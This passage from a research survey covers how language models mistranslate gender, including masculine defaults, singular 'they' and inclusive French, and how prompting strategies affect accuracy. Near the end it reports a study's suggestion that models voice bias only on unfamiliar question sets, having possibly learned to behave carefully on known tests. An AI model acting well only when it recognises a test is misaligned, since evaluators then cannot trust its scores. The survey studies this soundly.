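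The related model with further training on translation instructions gave the correct gender for 52.0% of women, but its accuracy for men fell to 72.9%. Some of the gain for women could come from writing more feminine forms overall, but some came from better use of the gender clue, since the share of pairs with both genders correct rose from 13.1% to 36.7%. An instruction about inclusive spelling addresses neither the failure to use the clue nor the tendency to default to masculine forms, so there is little reason to expect it to produce more feminine terms for women engineers.

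### Jobs associated with women

If stereotypes alone decided the gender, the models should do better on female versions when most people in the job are women. Jourdan and colleagues broke down their quality scores by occupation to check. These are the average BLEU scores of the four models under the baseline prompt:

| Occupations held | Female versions | Male versions | Male advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
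| Mostly by women | 42.51 | 43.61 | 1.10 |
| Mostly by men | 43.68 | 47.28 | 3.60 |
| By both at similar rates | 46.45 | 51.23 | 4.78 |

Male versions score higher even for jobs such as nurse and dietitian, except with Llama3.1-8B, which has a BLEU score of 43.15 for female versions of these jobs and 42.64 for male ones. Its COMET scores also favor the female versions. Jourdan and colleagues suggest that French writers have long used masculine titles even in professions where women predominate. The stereotype that these jobs are female seems to offset most of the masculine default. But it can't explain why the balanced occupations have the widest gap. BLEU is also computed over whole sentences, so some of the differences between rows may come from wording other than the occupation terms.

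Direct counts of job titles support the first point. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* measured how often 15 systems, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, used masculine job titles when translating from Basque. Women hold 96.5% of housekeeping jobs in the Basque Country, but the reported bias score for that job implies that about 90% of the French translations were masculine. Nurse was the only occupation that several systems consistently translated with mostly feminine titles.

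Jourdan and colleagues do not break down the effect of the instructions by stereotype. The few extra feminine titles from Llama3.1-8B may be for nurses, whose feminine form was already fairly likely, or for mechanics, which would be a more impressive change.

### Ambiguous occupations in four other languages

*GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) examined how systems translate a job title when nothing else in the sentence indicates a gender. The researchers wrote 30 short English sentences, such as "The assistant finished the work", with ten occupations held mostly by women, ten mostly by men and ten by both. Adding each of 15 adjectives, some more associated with one gender, gave another 450 sentences. A final 30 replaced "the work" with "their work". The researchers had DeepL, Google Translate, GPT-4o and EuroLLM, a 9-billion-parameter model for European languages, translate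 the sentences into Greek, German, Spanish and Dutch, and labelled the translations by hand.

Excluding sentences with "their", the average share of masculine translations was 73.5% in Spanish, 72.25% in Greek and 67.25% in German. GPT-4o had the highest average across the three languages, 76.67%, above both conventional translation services. EuroLLM had the lowest, partly because more of its translations were faulty. Rescigno and colleagues likewise found that two translation systems based on language models translated people of ambiguous gender as masculine far more often than feminine.

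Adjectives had little influence on jobs held mostly by men or by a balance of men and women, which were translated as masculine in 87% to 93% of cases. For jobs held mostly by women, "pleasant" and "shy" made a masculine translation less likely. A female stereotype could thus weaken the masculine default, much as in FairTranslate, but a balanced workforce had almost no such effect.

Most Dutch translations counted as neutral, because Dutch speakers use most job titles for anyone. This result depends on the labelling method. Hackenbuchner and colleagues based their labels on the main Dutch dictionary, but when they had GPT-4o label the same translations, it labelled most of them male.

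The word "their" did not make translations into the other languages more neutral. No system translated more than 7% of the sentences with "their" neutrally into Greek, German or Spanish. In Dutch, the word made translations less neutral, because three of the four systems often translated "their work" as "zijn werk" (his work), although they had usually translated "the work" neutrally. GPT-4o kept 70% of these Dutch sentences neutral.

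### Asking for every version

A user can also ask for several translations and choose among them. Vanmassenhove tried this in May and June 2023 with the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT. She gave it 50 English sentences to translate into Italian, most of which mentioned at least one person of unknown gender. One prompt simply asked for a translation, and the other asked for "all the possible alternatives in terms of gender".

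With the plain request, five translations included every valid alternative. Three of these gave both endings, as in "voltato/a" (turned), and two happened to need no gendered word. Asking for alternatives raised the number of fully correct answers to 16, but half of the 50 answers still lacked a valid version, and every missing version was feminine. For instance, a paediatrician of unknown gender appeared only as a man.

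Gender errors also rose from two sentences to 17. In one sentence the model correctly translated "my mother", then offered versions about a father, a brother and a sister. In another it gave the masculine and feminine for a psychiatrist, then added two versions about a gynaecologist. Vanmassenhove concludes that the male bias seemed to become more prevalent when she asked for alternatives. Her counts are more mixed, with more complete answers and many more wrong ones. She did not ask specifically for gender-neutral Italian, and the model never offered it.

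Hackenbuchner and colleagues used almost the same wording two years later, on their 30 basic sentences. EuroLLM praised the user's concern about gender but gave little usable output. GPT-4o did much better:

| Language | Versions per sentence | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral or inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 2.4 | 47% | 50% | 2% |
| German | 3.8 | 29% | 29% | 17% |
| Spanish | 2.6 | 43% | 39% | 8% |
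| Dutch | 2.7 | 7% | 36% | 54% |

Some of the remaining versions gave both genders at once, and some had errors. Between 89% and 99% of the versions were correct, depending on the language, but the model followed no consistent strategy. Some of its alternatives only reworded "finished the work".

The improvement may not be due to the newer model, because the tests differ in difficulty. A GENDEROUS sentence has one person, while one sentence in Vanmassenhove's source collection has four people or groups of unknown gender. If Italian marked the gender of each, a complete list would need 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions.

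Hackenbuchner and colleagues conclude that a suitable prompt can reduce GPT-4o's masculine default, but their figures support a narrower claim, that the model can write the other forms when a user asks for them. In Spanish, GPT-4o's masculine share fell from 80% of single translations to 43% of the alternatives. However, a list with one masculine and one feminine version is always 50% masculine, even if the model would still choose the masculine whenever it had to give one answer.

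When the model writes a list, it can put the masculine form first, and the request for something different then makes the feminine form likely to come next. This can happen without any change in the model's preference for the masculine.

The two requests also suit different sentences. When nothing indicates the gender of "an engineer", a list can cover every valid reading, and someone who knows the engineer can pick the right one. For a dietitian with "her patients", only the feminine is correct, and a list of all genders would add wrong translations to the right one, as happened with the mother who was translated as a father. FairTranslate instructs the model to give one version that fits the person, which is also what a subtitle or an automatic translation of a web page needs. If the software in these settings takes the first item in a list, and the model puts the masculine first, the translation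 will again be masculine by default.

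## Why do the instructions fail when the pronoun is far from the occupation?

FairTranslate's counts show how rarely the models used inclusive French, but not what they wrote instead. To find out how the models translated the English pronoun "they", Jourdan and colleagues recorded the French pronoun in each translation of the 246 inclusive sentences that contain it. They left out sentences whose only clue is a related word such as "their". In 177 of the 246 sentences, "they" is near the occupation. In the other 69, it is as far from the occupation as the writers could put it.

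### What the models wrote instead of "iel"

An invented sentence of the near kind shows the options: "The mechanic is tired because they worked all night."

| French output | Second half of the sentence | Reading of "they" | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural pronoun ("ils", "elles", "iels") | "parce qu'ils ont travaillé…" | Several people | Wrong |
| Gendered singular ("il", "elle") | "parce qu'il a travaillé…" | One man or one woman | Wrong |
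| Inclusive singular ("iel") | "parce qu'iel a travaillé…" | One person, no gender given | Correct |
| No pronoun | "après avoir travaillé…" | Left open | Correct |

The scoring in the last row is lenient. "Le mécanicien est fatigué après avoir travaillé toute la nuit" counts as correct because it has no pronoun, although its noun and adjective are both masculine.

Gemma2-2B wrote a plural in more than 80% of the 69 sentences where the pronoun was far from the occupation, and in about half of the 177 where it was near. A gap of 30 points is about five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B nearly always wrote a plural, even when the pronoun was near the occupation, so distance can't be their main problem.

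Llama3.3-70B is the model in which the effect of the instructions clearly depended on distance. In near sentences, the linguistic instruction led it to use a singular pronoun, though a gendered one such as "il", and the combined instruction produced "iel" more often. In far sentences, the translations were as poor as without the instructions. But the test can rule out only a large improvement in far sentences, because each one accounts for 1.4 percentage points and a rise in "iel" from 2% to 6% would be about three sentences.

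### The steps from "they" to "iel"

A longer invented passage, about as long as the average far sentence, shows what changes with distance: "The mechanic arrived at the garage before dawn. Two lorries were waiting in the yard, and the drivers wanted them back by noon. After six hours of repairs, they washed their hands and sent the drivers the bill."

A model has to get all of the following steps right to produce a fully inclusive translation that keeps the pronoun, though it doesn't have to work through them one at a time.

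| Step | Near sentence | Far passage | Help from the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the antecedent | "Mechanic" is the only person | "Mechanic", "lorries" and "drivers" compete | None |
| See that "they" is singular | There is one mechanic | Both nouns nearest to "they" are plural | None stated |
| Choose the form | "iel" | "iel" | The linguistic instruction supplies the word, the moral one an aim |
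| Keep agreement | "Lea mécanicien.ne est fatigué.e" | "Lea mécanicien.ne est arrivé.e" | The linguistic instruction has patterns for determiners and nouns, but no example of an adjective or participle |

In the near sentence, a model can find the antecedent by picking the only person mentioned. In the passage, it needs some knowledge of the world to work out that the pronoun refers to the mechanic, because lorries can't wash their hands and the drivers can't have sent the bill they received.

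If a model starts from the assumption that "they" is plural, the passage also gives it less evidence against that assumption. "Ils" can refer to the drivers, which gives fluent French in which the drivers send the bill to themselves. In the near sentence, the French reads oddly because "ils" has no plural noun to refer to.

Agreement also gets harder, because the model has to choose the mechanic's gender before it writes any pronoun. It can read the whole English text first, but the clue comes 27 words after "mechanic" in the passage, compared with four in the near sentence. If the model has already written "Le mécanicien", "il" agrees with that masculine noun and "iel" doesn't.

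This account explains much of Llama3.3-70B's behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain why the model wrote singular pronouns in near sentences under the linguistic instruction, which doesn't specify that "they" is singular. Perhaps the model did so because every form in the instruction's list is singular. The gendered "il" is easier to explain, since the instruction allows inclusive forms only on request.

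### Can models do each step on its own?

Choosing the form is now easy for strong models, at least in English. In *Do They Understand Them?*, Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave models a person's pronouns and then a sentence about that person with a gap to fill. When the pronoun was "they", GPT-4o filled the gap correctly in 98.2% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 99.1%. Models from before 2023 had averaged 31.0% on an earlier version of the test.

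DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, scored only 24.0% with "they", but it did no better with "he" (21.0%). With a few worked examples in the prompt, its score for "they" rose to 99.7%. The low scores were evidently due to the task format rather than the pronoun.

However, the gap-filling test leaves out the first two steps. The model doesn't have to work out whom "they" refers to or whether it means one person, because the prompt states the pronoun and the person's name comes just before the gap. Tang and colleagues also had models infer a person's gender identity from a pronoun, but that task used "he", "she" and newly coined pronouns such as "xe", not "they".

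In a November 2026 study of recognising singular "they", *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) collected 174 real uses of the pronoun from the discussion site Reddit and divided them into three types. Plural "they" refers to a group. Generic "they" goes with an expression that could apply to many people, such as "any expert". Specific singular "they" refers to one particular person, as in FairTranslate. More than 40 combinations of model and prompt and 73 people sorted the examples.

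The best model, the open-weight Kimi K3, was right in 94.5% of cases. The better half of the human annotators averaged 78.5%, and only one person beat the model. But the model was significantly worse at specific singular "they" than at plural "they", while the people did about equally well on both. Hartmann links this to a bias in language models towards common usage.

Plural "they" is by far the most common use in ordinary text, so a model that always treats "they" as plural will usually be right. This plural default resembles the masculine default, and the two together favour "ils", the masculine plural, which is also the typical error in FairTranslate.

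These scores don't carry over directly to translation. Hartmann's prompt defined the three types and asked which one applied. FairTranslate's prompts ask only for a translation, and a model that can classify a pronoun correctly may still not use that ability when translating.

In Manna and colleagues' English-to-Italian experiment, training on translation data increased attention to the pronoun but did not improve gender accuracy. Further training on translation instructions, which produced the model TowerInstruct, did improve accuracy. It also lowered "Prior Bias", their term for the masculine share of a model's gendered translations when the source has no gender clue, from about 85% to 75.2%.

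TowerInstruct also used clues more evenly than Llama 2. The "he" and "she" sentence pairs it got right were split almost equally between jobs associated with women and jobs associated with men. But mBART, an older translation model that takes no instructions, got slightly more of the pairs right than TowerInstruct (38.5%). Training on instructions helped this family of models, but being large language models gave them no clear advantage.

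Manna and colleagues' attention measurements are relevant to the first step. In one part of TowerInstruct, attention to the feminine pronoun was 0.19 when the model wrote the job title of the person the pronoun referred to, and 0.04 when it wrote the other person's. The model seems to distinguish the two people. But the measurements come only from pairs that the models had translated correctly, so they don't show how often the models succeed. They also cover only single sentences, in which the pronoun is never far from the noun.

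### Antecedents in earlier sentences

Before FairTranslate, researchers had tested longer distances mainly with pronouns for things. German has three words for "it", and the right one depends on the gender of the German noun. *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation* (2023) found that accuracy on such pronouns was essentially random when the system was given no preceding sentence. Accuracy kept rising as the system was given more text, up to seven or eight sentences. Translation systems can therefore benefit from text far from the pronoun.

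Language models a generation older than those tested in FairTranslate made poorer use of context. *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?* (Mohammed and Niculae, 2024) tested nine models on pronouns whose antecedent was one to five sentences back. In French, the best, the 13-billion-parameter TowerInstruct, produced the right pronoun in 40.4% of cases. A small conventional translation model reached 65.0%, although its general translation scores were well below TowerInstruct's.

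They then replaced the antecedent with a word of a different gender. A model that relied fully on the antecedent should now almost never write the original pronoun. TowerInstruct still wrote it in 30.3% of cases. The ten-point drop shows that the model used the antecedent to some extent, but most of its correct pronouns seem to have come from other cues, such as the frequency of each pronoun or other words in the text.

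Clues about a person's gender can also help when they are in a neighbouring sentence. Gete and Etchegoyhen (2024), in *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?*, trained English-to-French systems with and without access to one preceding sentence. They measured how often each system ranked the correct feminine translation of a woman's job above the masculine one. The extra sentence raised this from 14.21% to 42.08%. The gain was 28 percentage points for jobs associated with women and 22 for jobs associated with men, so the clue helped less when it went against the stereotype.

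### Is distance really the cause?

FairTranslate's near and far examples differ in more than distance. The far ones are twice as long, often run over several sentences, and tell different stories. Longer texts also tend to mention more people and things. Any of these differences could make the pronoun harder to translate.

The dataset's quality scores appear to contradict the distance explanation. With the baseline prompt, averaged over the four models, inclusive versions score 13.8 BLEU points below male versions in near sentences but only 5.7 below in far ones. The COMET gap also shrinks, from 5.3 points to 1.9. However, a few wrong pronouns and endings make up a smaller part of a longer text, which is enough to explain the narrower BLEU gap.

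General translation quality is a poor guide to whether a model has kept track of the people in a text. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) had language models translate short texts about, for example, an architect and "her" career into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Human evaluators then counted the people in the translations. High translation quality was not associated with accurate counts.

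Greater distance doesn't always reduce accuracy. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (2018) found that when a German pronoun's antecedent was in an earlier sentence, accuracy rose with the number of sentences back to it. The study attributes this to the sentences in between, which often repeat the clue by using another pronoun for the same noun. FairTranslate's far sentences were designed to delay the first clue, so they probably contain little of this repetition.

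Extra text can also increase gender bias. Gete and Etchegoyhen translated parliamentary sentences from Basque into Spanish. Adding a preceding sentence with no clue to gender raised the system's accuracy from 90% to 98% for masculine forms and lowered it from 10% to 2% for feminine ones. When the added sentence came from a public lecture instead, accuracy was 88% for masculine forms and 12% for feminine ones. The topic of parliament had apparently strengthened the masculine default. A long passage about repairing lorries might have the same effect on the translation of "mechanic" before the model takes "they" into account, though nobody has tested this in FairTranslate.

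Even a strong recent model can do worse with more text. Hartmann let GPT-5 open the Reddit discussion around a comment, and it did worse with access than without on comments that called for this context. In one run it opened 106 discussions but needed only 28 of them, according to Hartmann's labels. Its accuracy was 84% when it opened a discussion and 94% when it did not. Part of that difference may be because it opened discussions for harder comments, but this can't explain why access lowered its score on the same set of comments.

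The position of the occupation matters as well. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025) tested cues that might affect how a system interprets a pronoun, including whether the noun is the subject of the sentence, whether it is the most recent noun before the pronoun, and names and stereotypes. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from conventional translation models and measured how much these varied. Most of the cues had a significant effect. The translations generally varied less with masculine cues and more with feminine ones.

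Staliūnaitė and colleagues give an example close to FairTranslate's near sentences: "The mechanic called to inform someone that they had completed the repair." The OPUS-MT models translated the mechanic only as a man, in French and three other languages. With "she" in place of "they", some of the French translations were feminine. The researchers treat "they" as leaving the gender open, so they accept a masculine translation but expect an unbiased model to produce feminine ones too. Across the whole test, the French translations varied less with "they" than with "he" or "she", the opposite of what the researchers wanted.

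Finally, some of the plurals may be legitimate. Jourdan and colleagues acknowledge that a minority of their sentences can be read as either singular or plural, but they don't report how many of these are near and how many are far. Passages that mention more people probably allow a plural reading more often. If 10 of the 69 far sentences did, "ils" would be defensible in about 14% of the far set. That would still leave most of Gemma2-2B's plurals unexplained.

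### What a controlled test would vary

A better test would keep the wording and move only the distance. For example, a sentence about the weather could come either after the pronoun or between the occupation and the pronoun:

- "The mechanic is tired. They worked all night. The garage was cold, and it rained until dawn."
- "The mechanic is tired. The garage was cold, and it rained until dawn. They worked all night."

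Both texts have the same words and the same number of sentences. Further versions could add a plural noun such as "the drivers" to the weather sentence, or a second pronoun for the mechanic, to measure those effects separately. People would first have to confirm that "they" means the mechanic in each text.

Each text also needs a version with "he" and one with "she". If the models get a distant "she" wrong as often as a distant "they", they have a general problem with distant clues. If they get only "they" wrong, they have trouble either recognising it as singular or producing the inclusive form, and the kind of wrong pronoun they produce would distinguish between the two.

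Mohammed and Niculae's replacement method could be adapted to number by changing "The mechanic is" to "The mechanics are". A model would get credit only if it wrote a singular pronoun, or none, for one mechanic and a plural one for several. Without this check, an instruction that made a model write "iel" for every "they" would look like a complete success.

The test would also have to be larger. A comparison of separate sentences needs about 390 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between rates near 50%. Matched texts like the two above would reduce that number, and running them under all four of FairTranslate's prompts would show whether the combined instruction stops working as the pronoun gets farther from the occupation.

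## Does it help to make the model work out the person's gender first?

None of FairTranslate's instructions helps a model work out whom a pronoun refers to. Chain-of-thought prompting can get the model to write out this reasoning before it translates, so that the translation can build on it. Models trained to reason now often do this without being asked, but in 2024 users had to ask for it. Sant and colleagues compared it that year with several simpler prompts.

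### Six prompts for one model

The 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 translated WinoMT, the test with two people and one pronoun per sentence, into Catalan and Spanish. Every prompt contained five sample translations. In the baseline, the samples were general sentences in which gender hardly mattered. The six other prompts used samples about people, either taken from TED talks or invented to contradict stereotypes, and some added an explanation or reasoning steps.

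| Samples in the prompt | Added to them | Accuracy, Catalan | Accuracy, Spanish | ΔG, Catalan | ΔG, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sentences (baseline) | Nothing | 46.4% | 53.3% | 25.9 | 23.7 |
| Talks | Nothing | 46.9% | 49.9% | 21.2 | 27.3 |
| Talks | Explanation of gender bias | 46.9% | 50.6% | 19.3 | 23.9 |
| Invented | Nothing | 46.6% | 49.8% | 15.6 | 24.3 |
| Invented | Detailed steps, people called "human entities" | 54.5% | 59.5% | 9.9 | 14.1 |
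| Invented | Detailed steps, people called "agents" | 55.2% | 60.6% | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Invented | Short steps | 58.8% | 65.0% | 8.4 | 9.7 |

A ΔG closer to zero means more equal treatment of men and women.

The explanation was more detailed than FairTranslate's moral instruction, which only stated aims. It included the fact that English lacks grammatical gender, along with instructions to take each person's gender from pronouns, possessives and names, and to choose at random where there was no clue. Adding the explanation to the talk samples left Catalan accuracy unchanged and raised Spanish accuracy by 0.7 points, though Spanish remained below the baseline.

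The invented samples worked no better on their own. In Catalan they cut ΔG by ten points but left accuracy almost unchanged, which suggests that the model wrote feminine forms more often without getting better at choosing when to use them. Accuracy rose clearly only when the same samples included reasoning steps. Sant and colleagues write that this surprised them, because they had expected prompting to reduce the bias fairly easily.

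They found their prompts by trial and error on WinoMT itself, so the best score may be slightly too high. Still, a gain of about 12 points on 3,888 sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

### One sentence through the short prompt

The best prompt asked for a translation and added "Proceed step by step." Each of its five samples then had a line of reasoning between the English and the translation. This is one of the Spanish samples, with the end of each sentence left out:

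| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| English | The developer was upset with the designer because **she** was disappointed … |
| Reasoning | "she" (F) → "the developer" (Female) → "la desarrolladora" |
| Spanish | **La desarrolladora** estaba enojada con el diseñador porque estaba **decepcionada** … |

When the model gets a new sentence, it imitates the pattern and writes a reasoning line of its own first.

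A direct translation has to start with "el" or "la", and the stereotype of the male developer and the masculine default both favour "el". The reasoning line instead starts with "she", whose gender is obvious, links it to the person, and ends with a Spanish noun and its article. "La desarrolladora" then appears just before the translation, so the model only has to copy it.

An explanation of gender bias is the same for every sentence, so it can't include the fact that this developer is a woman. The model still has to find that fact and use it in a single step. Manna and colleagues found signs that a related model registered the pronoun without using it, and a written conclusion about the person's gender is harder to overlook.

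The detailed prompts give some support to this account. They took the model through five numbered steps: list the people, list the pronouns, match them, state each person's gender, and translate. The steps before the translation ended with "developer = female" and didn't include the Spanish noun. These prompts scored about four points lower than the short prompt in both languages. Sant and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama 2 handling schematic prompts better than elaborate ones. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the short prompt is both simpler and the only one that includes the noun.

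The format could be extended to singular "they". For a mechanic in FairTranslate, the line might read: "they" (one person, no gender given) → "the mechanic" → "lea mécanicien.ne". This would supply the two steps that FairTranslate's prompts leave to the model, finding the antecedent and identifying it as singular. Sant and colleagues covered only men and women, so we don't know whether this would work.

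### Where the gain shows up, and what it costs

A prompt can raise women's scores simply by making feminine forms more common. On a test with equal numbers of men and women, though, a model that ignores the pronoun can't get above 50%, because every woman it gets right by luck costs it a man. Most of WinoMT consists of pairs of sentences that differ only in "he" or "she". If a share *a* of the sentences in such pairs is right, then

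share of pairs with both right ≥ 2*a* − 1.

At 65.0% accuracy in Spanish, the model must have got both versions right in at least 30% of pairs. For the baseline, at 53.3% accuracy, that minimum is only about 7%. Sant and colleagues don't report the actual share, but scores improved for both genders. In Spanish, F1 rose from 65.3 to 73.3 for men and from 41.6 to 63.6 for women.

The gains were smaller on more natural text. On Gold BUG, a human-checked set of 1,717 English sentences from real sources, the short prompt raised accuracy from 57.8% to 59.8% in Catalan and from 58.9% to 63.7% in Spanish, although the F1 score for women rose by about 20 points in each. On the sentences from TED talks, where names and other words also reveal gender, the baseline was already around 90% and the prompt added a point or less. The invented samples have the same structure as WinoMT's sentences, and the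 prompt evidently works best on sentences of that kind.

Even with reasoning, Llama 2 did not outperform ordinary translation software. Google Translate scored 70.9% on WinoMT in Spanish, and NLLB, a conventional translation model from Meta, scored 60.9% in Catalan, both without reasoning.

Sant and colleagues also ran the short prompt on FLoRes-200, a general collection of translated sentences, to measure any loss in translation quality. BLEU fell by 0.2 to 2.5 points, depending on the language and the half of the collection, and COMET by 1.1 to 1.8 points on a scale of 100. They call this a small loss. It may occur because every sample in the prompt has a line about a pronoun and a person, while many general sentences have neither. If so, a user could avoid most of the loss by adding the reasoning step only when the source contains "he", "she" or a similar clue.

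### Putting the gender into the prompt

*Can Explicit Gender Information Improve Zero-Shot Machine Translation?* (Tran, Vu and colleagues, 2025) split the work into two requests. In the first, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters received an English sentence, the word for one person in it, such as "carpenter", and three solved examples. The researchers took whichever word, "male" or "female", the model gave a higher probability of coming next. In the second request, they gave this gender to the model that did the translating, either as a tag ("carpenter (female)") or as an instruction ("Use the feminine form for 'carpenter'").

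In response to the first request, the model gave the right gender in 99.34% of cases. This did not require working out coreference, because the researchers had already told the model which person to consider, and the pronoun always referred to that person. A program that answered "female" whenever it saw "she" would do just as well. In Sant and colleagues' prompts, the model had to find the right person itself.

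Tran and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on translation into German, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish. They also tried giving the models the wrong gender on purpose. These averages over the 20 combinations of model and language, calculated from their results, use a version of COMET that needs no reference translation:

| Gender information in the prompt | Average COMET score |
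|---|---|
| None | 83.37 |
| Correct, as a tag | 83.82 |
| Correct, as an instruction | 83.61 |
| Wrong, as a tag | 82.72 |
| Wrong, as an instruction | 82.06 |

Correct tags helped in 18 of the 20 combinations and correct instructions in 14. Wrong information lowered the score in every combination, and by more than correct information raised it. One likely reason is that the models already got many people's genders right, so a correct tag often had nothing to fix, while a wrong one could spoil a good translation. The models evidently relied heavily on the stated gender, even when the source pronoun contradicted it. A mistake in the first step of a two-step system is therefore likely to end up in the translation.

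Tran and colleagues conclude that gender information consistently reduces gender errors, but they never counted gender errors. COMET scores change little when a word has the wrong gender ending, so a half-point difference could reflect many corrections or few. They also had Llama 3.3 judge pairs of translations. It chose the version with correct tags 20 to 42 percentage points more often than the plain one. But the same model had inferred the genders, and its judging prompt specified which gender to look for. The result is good evidence that the translations matched the tags, and weaker evidence that they were better in other ways.

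### When a sentence has two people

Lee, Koh and colleagues (2024) had already stated people's genders in prompts in *Fine-grained Gender Control in Machine Translation with Large Language Models*. Their prompts listed each person with a pair of pronouns, as in "for the designer, use he/him". They translated into French, Spanish and Italian with ChatGPT 3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, both long out of date.

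Stating in the prompt whether the speaker was male or female raised ChatGPT's accuracy in French from 56.7% to 95.3% on talks where only the speaker's gender was unknown. This accuracy covers only gendered words that match the reference translation. On another test, Lee and colleagues found lower accuracy for gendered words that did not match it.

In sentences with two people, controlling one person's gender disturbs the other's, a problem called gender interference. When the source made neither person's gender clear, the models were up to 24.2 points less accurate if the prompt gave the two people different genders than if it gave them the same one. Accuracy dropped mainly for women.

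WinoMT let them test a harder combination. The pronoun settles one person's gender, and the prompt assigned the opposite gender to the other person. These are ChatGPT's results in French:

| Stated in the prompt | Accuracy for the pronoun's person | Accuracy for the other person |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.0% | 41.8% |
| The other person's gender | 42.7% | 84.5% |
| Both genders | 76.9% | 82.7% |

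Telling the model that the designer was a man made it more likely to translate the female developer as a man too, even though "she" was still in the sentence. Across both models and all three languages, scores for the person with the pronoun fell by 9 to 23 points. Stating both genders reversed the drop, but someone, or some earlier step, has to identify both first.

WinoMT normally scores only the person the pronoun refers to, so the accuracy figures for the reasoning prompts don't measure whether the other person's gender changed too. In four of the five samples by Sant and colleagues, the two people have different genders in the translation, which may have discouraged the model from making them match. Tran and colleagues give an example of what can happen without such samples. In "The mechanic fixed the problem for the editor and she charged a thousand dollars", they take "she" to be the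 mechanic. The larger Qwen model first made the mechanic male and the editor female in Italian. When the prompt included the mechanic's gender, the model made the mechanic female ("la meccanica") but kept the editor female too, although the editor's gender is unknown.

Lee and colleagues also had ChatGPT infer the gender before translating, on texts where the clue is in the sentence before the one with the gendered words. ChatGPT began its answer with a statement such as "we can infer that" a given person uses "she/her". Averaged over the three languages, accuracy for women was 84.9% with this step and 81.7% with sample translations alone. When the researchers' software extracted the gender and the prompt stated it, accuracy was 88.4%. Inferring the gender therefore gave just under half the improvement that being told it did, which fits the difficulty models have with distant antecedents.

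### Choosing examples the model gets wrong

In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) tried to draw the model's attention to the pronoun without asking it to reason. They used Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model from the first generation trained to follow instructions. For each translation, they estimated how much each English word contributed to the choice of the translated job title. The pronoun contributed about 14% less when the model mistranslated a woman's job title than when it got the title right. For men there was no consistent difference, as one would expect if the model defaults to the masculine and uses the pronoun only to choose the feminine.

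The researchers then picked four WinoMT sentences in which the pronoun had contributed very little, translated them by hand, and put them before each new request as examples. In Spanish, accuracy rose from 65.1% with no examples to 72.2% with these four, compared with 68.9% with four chosen at random. In German, accuracy was 67.5% with no examples, 69.8% with the selected four and 67.4% with random ones, so random examples didn't help there.

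The comparison somewhat favours the chosen samples, because the researchers tried three ways of translating the second person in those samples and reported the best one, but tried only one way in the random samples. The benefit also varied by job. The gap between men and women narrowed from 0.41 to 0.17 for appraisers but widened from 0.38 to 0.70 for farmers.

These results qualify the finding that samples alone did nothing for Llama 2. Flan-T5 started from a prompt with no samples, while Llama 2's baseline already had five, and the two models differ in many other ways. The effect of a few samples seems to depend heavily on the model. The method is also dated because it requires access to a model's internal calculations, which companies don't provide for many of the strongest systems.

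### Is the bias gone or only hidden?

A reasoning prompt doesn't change the model itself, so its biases could return wherever the reasoning fails. The WinoMT results suggest that much of the stereotyping remained even with the prompt. With the short prompt, ΔG, which measures the masculine default, fell by more than half in both languages. ΔS, which measures stereotyping, fell much less, from 33.1 to 27.8 in Catalan and from 32.0 to 22.1 in Spanish.

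Stereotypes may enter when the model works out whom the pronoun refers to. If it links "she" to the editor because it associates mechanics with men, its reasoning will look orderly and the translation will follow from it. The error then occurs in the reasoning, which the user may not check.

Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, looked for hidden bias more directly, though in English question answering, not translation. They gave five open models multiple-choice questions with three answers: one that fits a gender stereotype, one that contradicts it, and one such as "Cannot be determined". The last answer was always correct because the questions lacked the necessary information. They compared the models' direct answers with their answers when prompted with "Let's think step by step."

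The effect depended on the model. On BBQ, a widely used set of such questions, reasoning raised the share of correct answers from 43.2% to 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 64.5% to 94.8% for Mistral-7B. For two Qwen models that mostly answered correctly without reasoning, it lowered the share on three of the four question sets. But when the smaller Qwen model picked a person, reasoning usually made its choices less stereotypical.

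Pearman and colleagues then examined the internal workings of three Qwen models. With reasoning, the models divided their attention more evenly between the stereotypical and the opposite answer, but the parts of the network most involved in biased answers stayed active. They also trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal state which kind of answer it would give, and most of these did well with and without reasoning. They conclude that reasoning corrects the models' outward behaviour but leaves gender bias in their internal representations.

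The classifiers are weak support for that conclusion. Any model about to answer "Cannot be determined", even an unbiased one, must somehow represent that choice in its internal state. Predicting the answer from that state therefore doesn't show that a stereotype caused it. The researchers also mention that a leak between training and test data may have inflated the classifiers' scores.

Their study of the models' written reasoning had more troubling results. They labelled 257 samples by hand and trained classifiers to label about 27,000 more. Some reasoning was logically sound and still led to a biased answer. Openly biased statements appeared only on the one question set released after the models' training data ended. The models may have learned to be careful with familiar tests. If so, their good results on those tests are weak evidence of how they would handle new questions.

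The findings carry over to translation only in part, because reasoning can find the clue in a WinoMT sentence, while the questions of Pearman and colleagues contain no clue and the right response is to say so. Translators face the same lack of evidence whenever the source leaves a person's gender open, and a prompt that asks for the gender first can then do harm. The first request in Tran and colleagues' method allows only "male" or "female", so the model would have to guess the gender of an engineer when the source doesn't reveal it. The second request would then give that guess to the translating model as a fact.

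## Can instructions produce neutral translations when the source gives no gender?

When the source doesn't give a person's gender, a user can ask for a gender-neutral translation so that the model doesn't have to guess. There are two ways to write a neutral translation, and each requires something different of the model.

### Rewording and new endings

The English sentence "I like being surrounded by my friends" reveals neither the speaker's gender nor the friends'. Piergentili and colleagues give several Italian translations:

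| Approach | Italian |
|---|---|
| Masculine for everyone | Mi piace essere **circondato dai miei amici** |
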